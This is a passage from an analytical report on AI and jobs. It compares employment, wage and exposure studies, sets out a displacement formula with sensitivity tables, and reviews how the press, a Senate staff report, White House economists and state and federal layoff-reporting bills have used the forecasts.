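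Studies of new graduates also conflict. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees start out with employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they move into lower-paying industries. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no unusual rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. They compared it with earlier summers, older graduates and young people without degrees, and also tried counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one as unemployed.

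Both results can be right. Fairlie and Wu average over all recent graduates, most of whom did not study the most exposed subjects. Their data also count an accounting graduate who takes a job in a shop as employed, while the Census Bureau's data record the graduate's lower earnings.

### Evidence from other countries

Danish researchers can observe which workplaces have adopted AI, while most American researchers have to infer it from occupations. According to Meng and Chen, Humlum and Vestergaard found no decline in early careers that they could link to adoption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a Danish study among those that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment.

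Elsewhere the pattern looks more like the American one. A British study cited in the same report found that firms with high AI exposure slowed their hiring, particularly for junior posts. French researchers cited by Meng and Chen found that, in highly exposed jobs, employers hired fewer young people and ended fewer of their contracts. In Sweden, where seniority rules affect whom a firm lays off, researchers warn that an age gap alone does not prove that technology replaced anyone.

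In August, Goldman's economists compared job openings across countries and found that openings had grown more slowly in industries more exposed to automation since the second half of 2022, most clearly in Germany, Australia and the United States. PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement* (2026) reports that call-centre employment was 39% below its trend in the United States, 33% below in Canada and 27% below in Germany. Call centres are the strongest case so far for an effect of AI on jobs, because AI could already do much of their work. Part of the shortfall may still reflect work that companies moved abroad, and the size of the gap depends on the years used to draw the trend.

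Freelance work changed faster than payroll employment, since clients can stop buying without dismissing anyone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. The report also cites separate research that found a 24% rise in demand for freelance machine learning programming.

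### Pay and job advertisements

If AI makes workers easier to replace, their pay could fall before their jobs disappear. Edlich and Slok (2026), two researchers at the investment firm Apollo, found evidence of this in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, which compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. In occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude for a large share of the work, real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The effect was largest for the lowest-paid quarter of workers (10.7%) and absent among top earners. Edlich and Slok put the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

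Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found nearly the reverse, with fewer jobs for young workers and little change in base pay. Their data leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which firms can cut more easily than salaries. They did find that pay rose slightly more slowly in exposed jobs among people who stayed at the same firm. There is more reason to doubt Edlich and Slok's result. Low-paid jobs that AI hardly affects had unusually large pay rises after the pandemic, which may make exposed occupations look worse by comparison. And if firms stopped hiring low-paid beginners, average pay in an occupation should rise.

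For the 2025 edition of its *AI Jobs Barometer*, the accounting and consulting firm PwC analysed close to a billion job advertisements from six continents, along with companies' financial results. It reported that revenue per employee had grown three times as fast, and wages twice as fast, in the industries most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Advertisements that asked for AI skills offered 56% more pay than others for the same occupation. The number of advertised jobs grew even in exposed occupations, though more slowly than in less exposed ones.

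This design covers far more countries than any payroll study. It shows what employers say they want and what pay they offer, but not whether they hired anyone or whom they stopped employing. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more advertisements with less intention of filling them, which would make demand for workers look stronger than it is. The 56% also does not measure how much a clerk's pay would rise after an AI course, because firms that ask for AI skills may be richer firms that pay more anyway, and their candidates may be more able in other ways. Higher revenue per employee in software and finance does not prove that AI raised it, because those industries differ from mining and hospitality in many other respects.

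### Which exposure scores predict best

Exposure scores have predicted little beyond slightly slower job growth for the workforce as a whole, but much larger differences in employment among workers aged 22 to 25. For these young workers, the choice of score makes little difference. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues repeated their analysis with five alternative scores, including the Felten index behind the IMF's figures and a score based on conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Each time, young workers' employment fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed group of occupations and rose in the least exposed.

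How people use AI predicts changes in employment better than how much they use it. Anthropic matches samples of conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks and labels each one as automation or augmentation. A clerk who pastes in a bank statement and asks for a finished list of matched payments is automating the task, while one who asks for comments on her own treatment of an unusual transaction is augmenting her work. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared the amount of use, the share that automates and the share that augments.

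Only the automating share of use predicted employment losses for the youngest workers. Their employment fell by about 10% more for each standard deviation increase in that share (a standard deviation is the typical distance of an occupation from the average). The effect shrank with age, and among workers over 40, occupations with more augmenting use gained slightly. This is the best evidence so far that the distinction between substitution and augmentation matters, though it covers only Claude's users. Meng and Chen found a difference in the same direction in the household survey, but their estimate was imprecise.

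Anthropic's economists Massenkoff and McCrory have built another measure from the same conversations. It counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible for a language model and people use Claude for it at work. Automated use counts in full, augmenting use counts as half, and each task is weighted by the time it takes. Meng and Chen warn that this measure depends on the older ratings, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it seems.

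The IMF separates safe jobs from threatened ones with a shielding index that counts both formal education and work experience as protection. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found evidence that contradicts this approach. They distinguished knowledge that people learn from books and courses from knowledge that they acquire on the job. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that depend on the first kind, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that depend on the second. The slower growth among young workers fades once the economists adjust for the share of graduates, but the faster growth among experienced workers remains. This suggests that work experience protects workers better than formal education does.

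## Which assumptions drive the numbers apart

Employment data cannot yet show which forecast is right, because the effects so far are small and the forecasts are for later years. But nearly all the forecasts depend on the same four quantities, whether or not the forecasters state them: how much work AI could do, how much of that work firms give to it, how many of the saved hours firms turn into job cuts, and how many displaced workers find other work. Combining these quantities in one formula can show which one affects the forecast most.

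### One formula for all the forecasts

displaced share = exposed work × share adopted × share of saved hours that becomes job cuts

net loss = displaced share × (1 − share reabsorbed)

This formula is an illustration. No issuer calculates its forecast in exactly this way, and the starting values are only plausible ones:

| Quantity | Starting value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed work | 25% | Goldman's estimate for the United States |
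| Share adopted | 50% | Arnon found that 40–50% of workers use a major new technology within ten years |
| Saved hours that become job cuts | 50% | Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected 1.4% more productivity and 0.7% fewer staff |
| Share reabsorbed | 80% | A value between recent American experience and Briggs's assumption that everyone finds work |

The data on recent experience come from a Labor Department survey that Lichtenberg reported on in October. It covers people who lost a job between 2023 and 2025 after holding it for at least three years. By January 2026, 72.9% of those aged 25 to 54 were working again, compared with 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64 and 38.6% of those aged 65 and over. Many in the oldest group had presumably retired.

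In an imaginary economy of 100 clerks, AI could do the work of 25. Firms give it half of that work, which saves 12.5 clerks' worth of hours. They turn half of that saving into job cuts, so about six clerks lose their jobs, and about five of the six find other work. In the American workforce of roughly 167 million, the same rates would displace 10.4 million people (6.25%) and leave 2.1 million of them without work (1.25%).

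The 6.25% is close to Goldman's older estimate of 6–7% by coincidence. Other defensible starting values would have given 3% or 14%.

### Changing one quantity at a time

The next table changes one quantity at a time and leaves the other three at their starting values. For exposed work, the low value is Goldman's 2023 estimate for a much weaker AI and the high value is McKinsey's 57%. For adoption, the low value is the quarter of American businesses that use AI today, according to Lichtenberg in December. For job cuts, the low value is 11%, the share of companies using AI to reduce headcount in a survey of 100 Goldman investment bankers about their clients, reported in Axios' *AI is not to blame for labor market woes (yet)* (2025). The low values for adoption and job cuts are shares of companies, used as rough substitutes for shares of hours. For reabsorption, the low value is the re-employment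 rate of people aged 55 to 64.

| Quantity changed | Low and high value | Displaced | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| Exposed work | 14% to 57% | 3.5% to 14.3% | 0.7% to 2.9% |
| Share adopted | 25% to 100% | 3.1% to 12.5% | 0.6% to 2.5% |
| Saved hours that become job cuts | 11% to 100% | 1.4% to 12.5% | 0.3% to 2.5% |
| Share reabsorbed | 57% to 100% | 6.3% | 2.7% to 0% |

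Because the formula multiplies its inputs, doubling any of the first three quantities doubles the result. Which of the three matters most depends only on how unsure forecasters are about each. Small differences also compound, so a forecaster who sets each of the three 50% higher than a colleague does will predict more than three times as much displacement. Predicted displacement is 0.4% of workers with all three at their low values and 57% with all three at their high values.

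Of the four quantities, only job cuts can be negative. In the earlier example of an accounting office, saving the same number of hours led to one or two job cuts when demand responded weakly and to new hiring when it responded strongly. The bankers' 11% is therefore low, but job cuts could be lower still.

Reabsorption doesn't affect the displaced share, but it can reduce the net loss to zero. The net loss depends on the share of displaced workers who are not reabsorbed, so when reabsorption is high, a small change in it has a large proportional effect. Raising it from 80% to 90% halves the net loss. Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei found that people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 were about ten percentage points more likely than other displaced workers to be unemployed a year later, according to Lichtenberg. If that gap lasted, and reabsorption were 70% instead of 80%, the net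 loss would rise by half.

The quantities also move together, so varying them one at a time misses their combined effect. In a recession, employers cut more jobs and displaced workers find fewer openings. If the share of saved hours that becomes job cuts rose from 50% to 75%, and reabsorption fell from 80% to 65%, the net loss would rise from 1.3% to 3.3% with no change in AI.

Peng estimates AI's drag on payrolls at about 0.1% of the workforce a year, which allows a rough check on the adoption figure. If AI could do 25% of work and firms turned half of the saved hours into job cuts, a drag of that size would imply that firms had automated only about 1% of the exposed work, even though a quarter of them use AI. The share of businesses using AI is therefore a poor guide to how much work they have handed over to it.

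### Goldman's alternative scenarios

Goldman's 2023 report includes a sensitivity test, which few of the people who quoted the 25% figure mentioned. Hatzius and colleagues varied how difficult a task AI could handle, how many workers it would displace and how quickly firms would adopt it. The last column below, which is not from their report, multiplies ten years of extra growth by 0.6, the ratio behind Briggs's later forecast that AI will displace 9% of workers.

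| Scenario | Work exposed | Extra productivity growth a year | Displaced in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less powerful AI (level 2) | 14% | 0.3 points | 2% |
| Slightly less powerful AI | 20% | 0.8 points | 5% |
| Baseline (level 4) | 25% | 1.5 points | 9% |
| Slightly more powerful AI | 26% | 2.4 points | 14% |
| Much more powerful AI (level 6) | 27% | 2.9 points | 17% |
| AI combined with robots | 35% | Not given | |
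| Baseline, adopted over 20 years | 25% | 0.7 points | 4% |
| Baseline, adopted over 30 years | 25% | 0.5 points | 3% |

Above level 4, exposure hardly rises because the fixed list of 13 activities limits it. Productivity growth still nearly doubles, most likely because of the 50% rule, which counts workers as replaced once their exposure reaches 50%. Suppose one worker in eight is a clerk, and a more capable AI raises clerks' exposure from 46% to 50%. Average exposure across the economy rises by only half a point, but an eighth of the workforce moves from "assisted" to "replaced". In Goldman's model, replaced workers add to growth because they take new jobs and produce something else.

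Hatzius and colleagues do not state how many workers are displaced in each scenario. In the baseline, displacing 7% of workers adds about 0.3 points a year to growth. If displacement alone explained the rise from the baseline to 2.9 points, roughly 40% of workers would have to be displaced. The economists probably also assumed that more capable AI would help the remaining workers more. The weakest scenario supports this, since growth there is 1.2 points lower than in the baseline, four times the drop expected if displacement simply stopped.

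The 25% exposure figure is therefore the output of Goldman's model that changes least when AI is assumed to be more capable. Between the weakest and the strongest AI, exposure doubles while growth rises almost tenfold. Someone looking only at exposure would conclude that it hardly matters whether AI can only work out the interest on a building loan (level 4) or can analyse the cost of care in every American hospital (level 6).

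Adding robots raises exposure by ten points, five times as much as the step from level 4 to level 6, because it brings in different workers. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) compares several indices and finds that the occupations most exposed to robots are largely those least exposed to language models. Adding robots therefore spreads exposure to other jobs more than it deepens exposure in office jobs.

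Slower adoption leaves exposure unchanged and halves AI's boost to annual growth, but the total gain is about the same, since 0.7 points a year for 20 years and 1.5 points a year for ten both come to roughly 15%. Forecasters who disagree only about speed may expect the same number of people to lose their jobs eventually. But they will expect very different unemployment, because a labour market can absorb 4% of workers losing their jobs in a decade far more easily than 9%.

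### How old the capability ratings are

In January 2026, Briggs and Dong still estimated that AI could automate 25% of American working hours, according to Edwards. They probably carried over both this figure and their estimate of a 15% productivity gain from 2023, although they used newer criteria to rank the jobs most at risk.

Goldman's baseline of level 4 no longer describes what AI can do. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) describes a current system that reasons, plans, searches the web and works in ordinary office software through the employee's own account. Such a system can collect, clean and analyse hospital cost data, which is level 6 work. For these activities, Goldman's "much more powerful" scenario is now closer to what AI can do than its baseline is.

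If the bank moved its assumption to level 6, the 25% would rise only to 27%, but the growth forecast would nearly double. By Briggs's ratio, the displacement forecast would also nearly double, from 9% to 17%. One reason not to go that far is that some level 6 work, such as ruling on a motion in court or watching over a patient in critical condition, needs more than skill with information. Another is that firms take years to use what AI can already do. Still, the bank's published range for displacement, 3–14%, does not reach the 17% its own model would give for an AI that can do level 6 work.

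The 2023 scores from Eloundou and colleagues have had an even longer life. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, trace their reuse in studies by universities, governments and AI companies up to 2026. They measure the scores' age with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4 stood at 126, and the best models were about 26% higher by mid-2026. In November, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, or 38% above GPT-4. (The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so these percentages are only a rough guide.)

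Mouchel and colleagues found that rating tasks again with newer models generally raised one kind of exposure and lowered others. They asked seven open-weight models to rate 18,796 pairs of tasks and occupations with a rubric updated for 2026. Most of the models put more tasks than GPT-4 had in the category that a chatbot can speed up without extra software. But the newer models put only 12% to 24% of tasks in the categories that depend on extra software or image recognition, compared with GPT-4's 41%.

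The count of exposed workers then depends on how much credit a task gets if it needs software that firms have yet to build. The table gives the number of Americans in occupations with exposure above 0.5:

| Credit for tasks that need extra software | 2023 scores | New ratings | New ratings, adjusted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
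| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much weight to give tasks that AI can speed up only with additional software, because the choice is about how far unrealised potential should count today. That seems too strong. Much of this software now exists, and researchers could check task by task whether it halves the time. Until they do, the choice of this arbitrary weight can change the count of exposed workers more than thirteenfold, a larger change than three years of AI progress produced in this study.

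The new ratings also have weaknesses. The raters were fairly small models, chosen so that others could repeat the work, but they were judging what much stronger systems can do. Their answers also depended on the prompt. When the researchers added news articles, research abstracts and a description of the workplace, and had the models break each task into parts, the share of workers rated above 0.5 fell from 53% to 30%.

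### How far the indices agree

Indices built on quite different principles rank occupations in much the same order. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 (1 would be perfect agreement) between GPT-4's 2023 scores and the Felten index behind the IMF's figures. In *AI and Jobs*, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) reached similar conclusions about past employment with every measure available to them.

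Indices from different generations agree much less. Lund and colleagues cite research by Frank and others, who compared measures from a whole decade and found them weakly related and in some cases opposed. According to the ILO's brief of February 2026, this is because older measures of computerisation pointed to low-paid, repetitive jobs, while newer ones point to analytical, administrative and managerial work. Frank and his co-authors predicted unemployment risk much better with five measures combined than with any single one.

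The indices agree far less on how much exposure there is. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had newer models apply Eloundou and colleagues' rubric and found that the share of the average job's tasks exposed to AI ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the model. Pairs of models agreed on as few as 57% of ratings. When the economists used the scores to estimate AI's effect on county employment, one model's ratings produced a statistically significant loss and another's produced a small, statistically insignificant gain.

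Yin later called for more careful numbers in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), but the article repeats the two percentages as shares of occupations rather than of tasks.

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, ran a similar test with nine models and data on British jobs. Correlations between the models' rankings ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, but the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%. Switching to another version from the same company changed the ratings as much as switching companies, while asking the same model again changed little. A forecaster who gets the same rating twice from one model may therefore be too confident in it.

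Some comparisons show closer agreement. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used three models from 2026 and a different rubric, which screens out physical tasks and then scores the rest on whether AI could learn them by trial and error. The models' average scores were between 29 and 33 out of 100, and their rankings of occupations had correlations of about 0.97. They may agree because the question is clearer or because recent models have become more alike. Their agreement does not prove them right, since all three could share the same mistake.

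Lund and colleagues, citing Yin's results, note that the models disagree most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical tasks. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an account of the same study, reports that Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower. The models also disagreed about advertising managers and chief executives. Their ratings of purely physical and purely linguistic jobs were more consistent.

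The largest changes between the 2023 scores and the usage-adjusted ratings of Mouchel and colleagues were these:

| Occupation | 2023 score | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| General paediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |

The two sets of scores still had a correlation of 0.85 across all occupations, so a high overall correlation can hide a complete reversal for a particular job. Much of a court reporter's work consists of being in the room and keeping up with live speech, though it looks like pure text. Goldman's method left market research analysts with most of their own work, but they now rank near the top.

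*Artificial Intelligence & Labor* (2026), a short research note, checks seven indices of exposure to AI against records of Claude use in 586 occupations. The indices ranked the occupations broadly correctly but missed how concentrated use is. The most exposed tenth of occupations accounted for about 45% of use. People in computing jobs used Claude more than their scores predicted, and people in office jobs used it less, although office jobs top most lists of jobs at risk. Claude is popular with programmers, so part of the gap may reflect who uses Claude rather than how people use AI in general.

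### What the issuers stand to gain

Banks and consultancies earn money from AI, and their forecasts may help them earn more. At the end of its 2023 report, Goldman discloses that it does business with a substantial percentage of the companies its researchers cover, trades in securities they discuss, and pays its analysts partly according to the bank's profitability, which includes investment banking revenue.

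On the same pages, the four economists certify that the report reflects their personal views and that the bank's business and client relationships did not influence them. Goldman's policy also bars analysts from owning shares in companies in the area they cover. McKinsey's research institute describes its work as independent and not commissioned by any client, although the firm sells advice on adopting AI. Statements like these rule out direct instruction, but people whose colleagues and clients are investing heavily in AI may still share an optimism about it.

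Goldman's forecast combines a large productivity gain with little lasting harm to workers, which is the most convenient result for a bank that finances AI companies. But the bank has also published findings that do not help to sell AI. In March 2026 its analysts found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, though they did find gains of around 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*). McKinsey based its 57% figure on the more sceptical of its experts.

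Commercial interest could help explain why productivity forecasts differ, because organisations with a stake in AI publish the higher ones. Goldman expects AI to add 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth, and Anthropic estimated 1.8 before adjustments, while Acemoglu expects less than 0.1 and Arnon's estimate peaks at 0.2. Exposure estimates don't show this pattern. Frey and Osborne, two academics, estimated 47% for the United States in 2013, almost twice Goldman's figure.

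Bias could explain that contrast, but so could the difference in methods, or the tendency of people who expect a great deal from AI to work for companies that invest in it. Academics also have positions to defend. Acemoglu, for example, told Goldman Sachs that he has argued for more than ten years that firms should invest in AI that complements workers. To isolate the effect of interests, researchers would have to give the same method and data to forecasters with and without a stake, and no such study appears to exist.

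Business ties shape some of the data. The bankers' survey that Axios reported put the share of companies using AI at 37%, while the Census Bureau estimated 10%. An investment bank's clients are larger than the average firm and can afford to try new technology earlier. The bankers may have answered honestly and still given a misleading picture of the country.

### The assumptions in order of effect

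For the number of people whom AI leaves without work, the evidence supports roughly this order:

1. Reabsorption. It moves the net loss from 2.7% of workers to nothing, and forecasters have the least evidence about it because few people have yet lost jobs to AI.
2. The share of saved hours that becomes job cuts. It changes displacement ninefold in the formula, and can turn a loss into a gain where demand grows quickly enough.
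3. AI's ability. In Goldman's scenarios it changes productivity growth almost tenfold, although it only doubles the exposure figure. It ranks below job cuts because the weakest scenarios are already out of date.
4. The definition of exposed work, including the list of activities, the treatment of robots, the cut-off and the choice of rater. Together these change displacement about fourfold.
5. The speed of adoption. It also changes displacement about fourfold within ten years, but slower adoption mostly postpones job losses.
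6. The issuer's interests. They may influence any of the other five, but nobody has measured by how much.

The best-known percentages, such as McKinsey's 57% and the ILO's 34%, differ mainly because of the fourth assumption.

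## How governments and the press have used the forecasts

Headlines and speeches that quote these percentages rarely include the definitions behind them. They can also turn an estimate of the work AI could do into a prediction of the jobs it will destroy. American politicians have cited the forecasts in support of policies as different as a 32-hour week and deregulation.

### From exposure to job loss

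UN News reported the ILO's 2025 index under a headline that begins "AI threatens one in four jobs" but describes transformation, not replacement, as the real risk. The opening can mislead when quoted alone, because the figure covers all four of the ILO's exposure levels, and only 3.3% of the world's workers are in the highest.

The shortened headline misleads readers mainly about the scale of the harm. The ILO's researchers do expect some harm, and they warn that partial automation could leave workers with fewer responsibilities, stagnating wages and less security.

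PYMNTS ran a story under a headline saying that, according to Goldman Sachs, AI "Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs". In the article itself, it reported that AI could displace these workers over ten years, and that Briggs, of Goldman Sachs, also expected AI to create new jobs. The headline replaced "could" with "will" and left out both the ten years and the new jobs. PYMNTS took the story from the investment site Seeking Alpha.

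Workplace Insight's article on McKinsey's figures, *AI and robotics could replace as many as 40 percent*, also had a headline stronger than its text. The headline refers to American jobs. The first sentence is milder, stating that machines could do these jobs if organisations chose to redesign the work. Further down, the article reports that McKinsey expects people to work in partnership with AI.

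The OECD's monitor of press reports about AI also includes Goldman's forecast. The monitor sorts reports into incidents, in which AI has caused harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. OECD's *Goldman Sachs Economist Warns AI May Displace 15 Million US Jobs* lists the forecast as a hazard. AI software wrote the entry, and the OECD warns that the monitor does not represent its official views. The summary includes Briggs's argument that the disruption may be temporary, which PYMNTS's headline leaves out. Because the hazards include forecasts, a rise in their number would not necessarily show that AI was becoming more dangerous.

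### Two policies from the same sources

In October 2025, the minority staff of the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee presented a Goldman Sachs estimate of jobs exposed to AI as a forecast of job losses. The staff work for Senator Bernie Sanders, the committee's senior minority member. Their report, *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), said that Goldman had predicted the worldwide loss of "300 million full-time jobs to automation". Goldman's article had said that AI could "expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation".

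They accurately quoted McKinsey's estimate that generative AI and other technologies could automate work that takes up 60–70% of employees' time. They also cited the World Economic Forum's finding that 40% of companies planned to cut staff because of AI, but left out the same survey's estimate that AI would create slightly more jobs than it displaced.

The staff then made their own estimate, which produced the number that the press quoted:

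1. They took 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations from O*NET.
2. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 whether AI and other machines could automate each task within ten years. The possible answers were no, yes with a person involved, partly, or fully.
3. They combined the answers into a score for each occupation, with core tasks counting twice as much as supplementary ones.
4. They converted each score into a percentage of employees displaced, multiplied it by the number of people in the occupation, and added up the results.

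The total was 97 million jobs, including 76% of bookkeeping clerks, 89% of fast food and counter workers and 40% of registered nurses. The error is in the fourth step, where the staff treated exposure as displacement, with no allowance for cost, slow adoption or rising demand. Their 97 million is about 58% of the American workforce. The formula in the previous section gives almost the same result if AI can do 57% of work and firms adopt it everywhere and cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved. Goldman's estimate for a period of the same length is 15 million.

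The staff conceded that nobody knows what will happen, and described their result as one possible future, with "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT". But they wrote in the subtitle that AI and automation "Could Destroy Nearly 100 Million U.S Jobs in a Decade". Axios used a similar headline, *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025), although its article mentions ChatGPT. The Hill's *Almost 100M jobs could be lost to AI, automation* attributes the figure to a "Senate report", which makes the work of one senator's staff sound like that of the whole Senate.

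The staff used these numbers to argue for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a tax on robots, seats for workers on company boards, and six other measures. The robot tax addresses displacement, since its revenue would go to workers harmed by AI, but the case for paid family leave, traditional pensions and a ban on share buybacks does not depend on AI displacing anyone.

Three months later the Council of Economic Advisers, the White House's own economists, used the same two documents from Goldman Sachs and McKinsey to make a different case. The table compares Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) with the staff's report:

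| Source | Used by Senate HELP Committee minority staff | Used by Council of Economic Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 300 million jobs lost worldwide | World output 7% higher after ten years |
| McKinsey, June 2023 | 60–70% of employees' time open to automation | World output 2.4–4.1% higher in the long run |

The Council set these figures among estimates of AI's effect on output that range from about 1% to more than 45%. It argued that AI investment, which had raised American output at an annual rate of 1.3% in early 2025, seemed to rule out the lowest of them. This conclusion does not follow, because building a data centre adds to output whether or not the centre proves useful, while Acemoglu's low estimate measures the economy's gains from using AI.

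In the part of its paper on jobs, the Council cited none of the exposure figures. It relied on studies of actual employment, which it said gave a mixed picture, and on Jevons' paradox, the idea that people may end up using more of a resource when it becomes more efficient to use. For AI to raise employment this way, the Council said, it must make workers much more productive, firms must pass on the savings in lower prices, and demand must then grow faster than the labour needed per unit falls. The third condition amounts to a price elasticity of demand above 1. The Council gave examples from coal, lighting and road traffic, and noted that employment of radiologists is at a historic high. It gave no elasticity for office services. The executives' answers in Yotzov and colleagues' survey implied an elasticity of about 0.6.

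The Council's paper supports the Trump administration's programme of deregulation, infrastructure and technology exports. The administration had already published its AI Action Plan, so it could use the forecasts to argue for a policy it had chosen before the paper appeared. The paper also excludes AI that could do every human task, as most bank and consultancy forecasts do.

### Counting layoffs

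Both U.S. parties have found it easier to agree on collecting data. The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, a 2025 Senate bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner, would require listed companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. The department would publish the totals. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced a version in the House in June 2026.

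Several states have acted sooner, mostly by changing the notices that employers must give before mass layoffs. The table draws mainly on Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026). Information on the New York bill comes from the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

| Measure | What employers would report | Status |
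|---|---|---|
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs, hires, unfilled posts and retraining | Bill in both houses |
| California SB 951 | Whether AI is responsible for mass layoffs, relocations or terminations | Governor signed it in September 2026; takes effect in July 2027 |
| New York layoff notices | Whether layoffs are related to AI | In force since 2025 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | How AI affects their workforce and business practices | Supporters were urging the governor to sign it in summer 2026 |
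| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technology | In force since October 2026 |

In the first year, no New York employer cited AI in a notice. Over the first eleven months of 2026, employers nationwide attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI, or 21% of the total, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Giella's two possible explanations for New York's result are that AI is not driving layoffs there or that employers are not reporting it. The second seems at least partly right, because a company may gain from telling investors that AI is saving it money but has little to gain from telling a regulator. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told her that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

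The federal bill is better designed. It would also require companies to count jobs they left unfilled because of AI, which layoff counts miss. Companies would report hiring alongside the losses, so readers could work out a net figure.

The bill still has gaps. Employers would decide whether a change was "substantially due" to AI, and the text contains no penalty for getting this wrong. A post counts only if someone held it in the previous quarter, so a growing firm that drops a plan to take on trainees would report nothing. The bill would therefore miss some of the weak hiring that much of the evidence on young workers concerns.

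The text of the bill cites no forecast. When the senators introduced it, Hawley said that experts expected AI to push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2025). No bank or international organisation discussed so far has made a similar forecast. The figure matches a prediction made in May 2025 by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, which Sanders's staff also quoted. The sponsors' figure was therefore probably a chief executive's personal prediction rather than the result of a published method.

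Other supporters make the stronger argument that the effects are still unknown. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor in the House, said that Congress does not yet know "when, how or to what extent" AI will change the workforce. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) describes a similar effort by a bipartisan pair of senators, and reports that experts think changes to tasks may matter more than mass unemployment. Disagreement among forecasters is a good reason to collect data, whoever turns out to be right.

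### The forecasters' own advice

The ILO and the IMF both publish recommendations with their estimates. According to UN News, the ILO wants governments to expand digital training, particularly for women and clerical workers, and to include AI in their plans for education and employment. It also wants workers to have a say in how employers introduce AI.

At the IMF, Cazzaniga and colleagues recommended safety nets and retraining everywhere, and other priorities according to how ready a country is. They built an AI Preparedness Index for this purpose from four groups of indicators:

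- digital infrastructure
- innovation and economic integration
- human capital and labour market policies
- regulation and ethics

Rich countries generally scored well, so the IMF's economists advised them to concentrate on innovation and adapting their laws. The economists advised poorer countries to build networks and teach digital skills first, because good regulation helps little where few people can use the technology.

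Their case for safety nets partly depends on a number from Goldman Sachs. They simulated AI's effect on incomes in Britain in three scenarios:

| Scenario | Change in total income, lowest earners | Change in total income, highest earners |
|---|---|---|
| AI does little to raise demand for the workers it assists | Not given | Higher, because of income from capital |
| AI strongly raises demand for the workers it assists | −2% | Almost +8% |
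| The same, with much higher productivity | +2% | Almost +14% |

The third scenario is the only one in which every income group gains. It assumes that AI raises workers' annual productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points for ten years. The IMF's economists cited Goldman's 2023 report to support this value. If Acemoglu's far lower estimate is right, the second scenario is closer to the truth, and governments would have to compensate the lowest income groups out of the gains of the highest. The IMF's economists left redistribution out of the model but acknowledged that it would affect the outcome.

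They also found reasons to doubt that retraining would be enough. In Britain and Brazil, graduates had moved more easily than people without degrees from jobs now at risk into jobs that AI may assist. Older people who lost a job were less likely than others to be working again within a year, and employers gain less from training someone close to retirement.

American lawmakers have proposed similar remedies. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes several bills, many of them about training. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) collects statements supporting a bill that would tax technology companies to pay for training and a stronger safety net, which goes further than the IMF's advice. The Office of Representative Foushee (2025) argued for retraining in a report on AI and jobs that cites 153,074 job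 cuts announced in October 2025. That figure includes cuts for every reason, not only AI.

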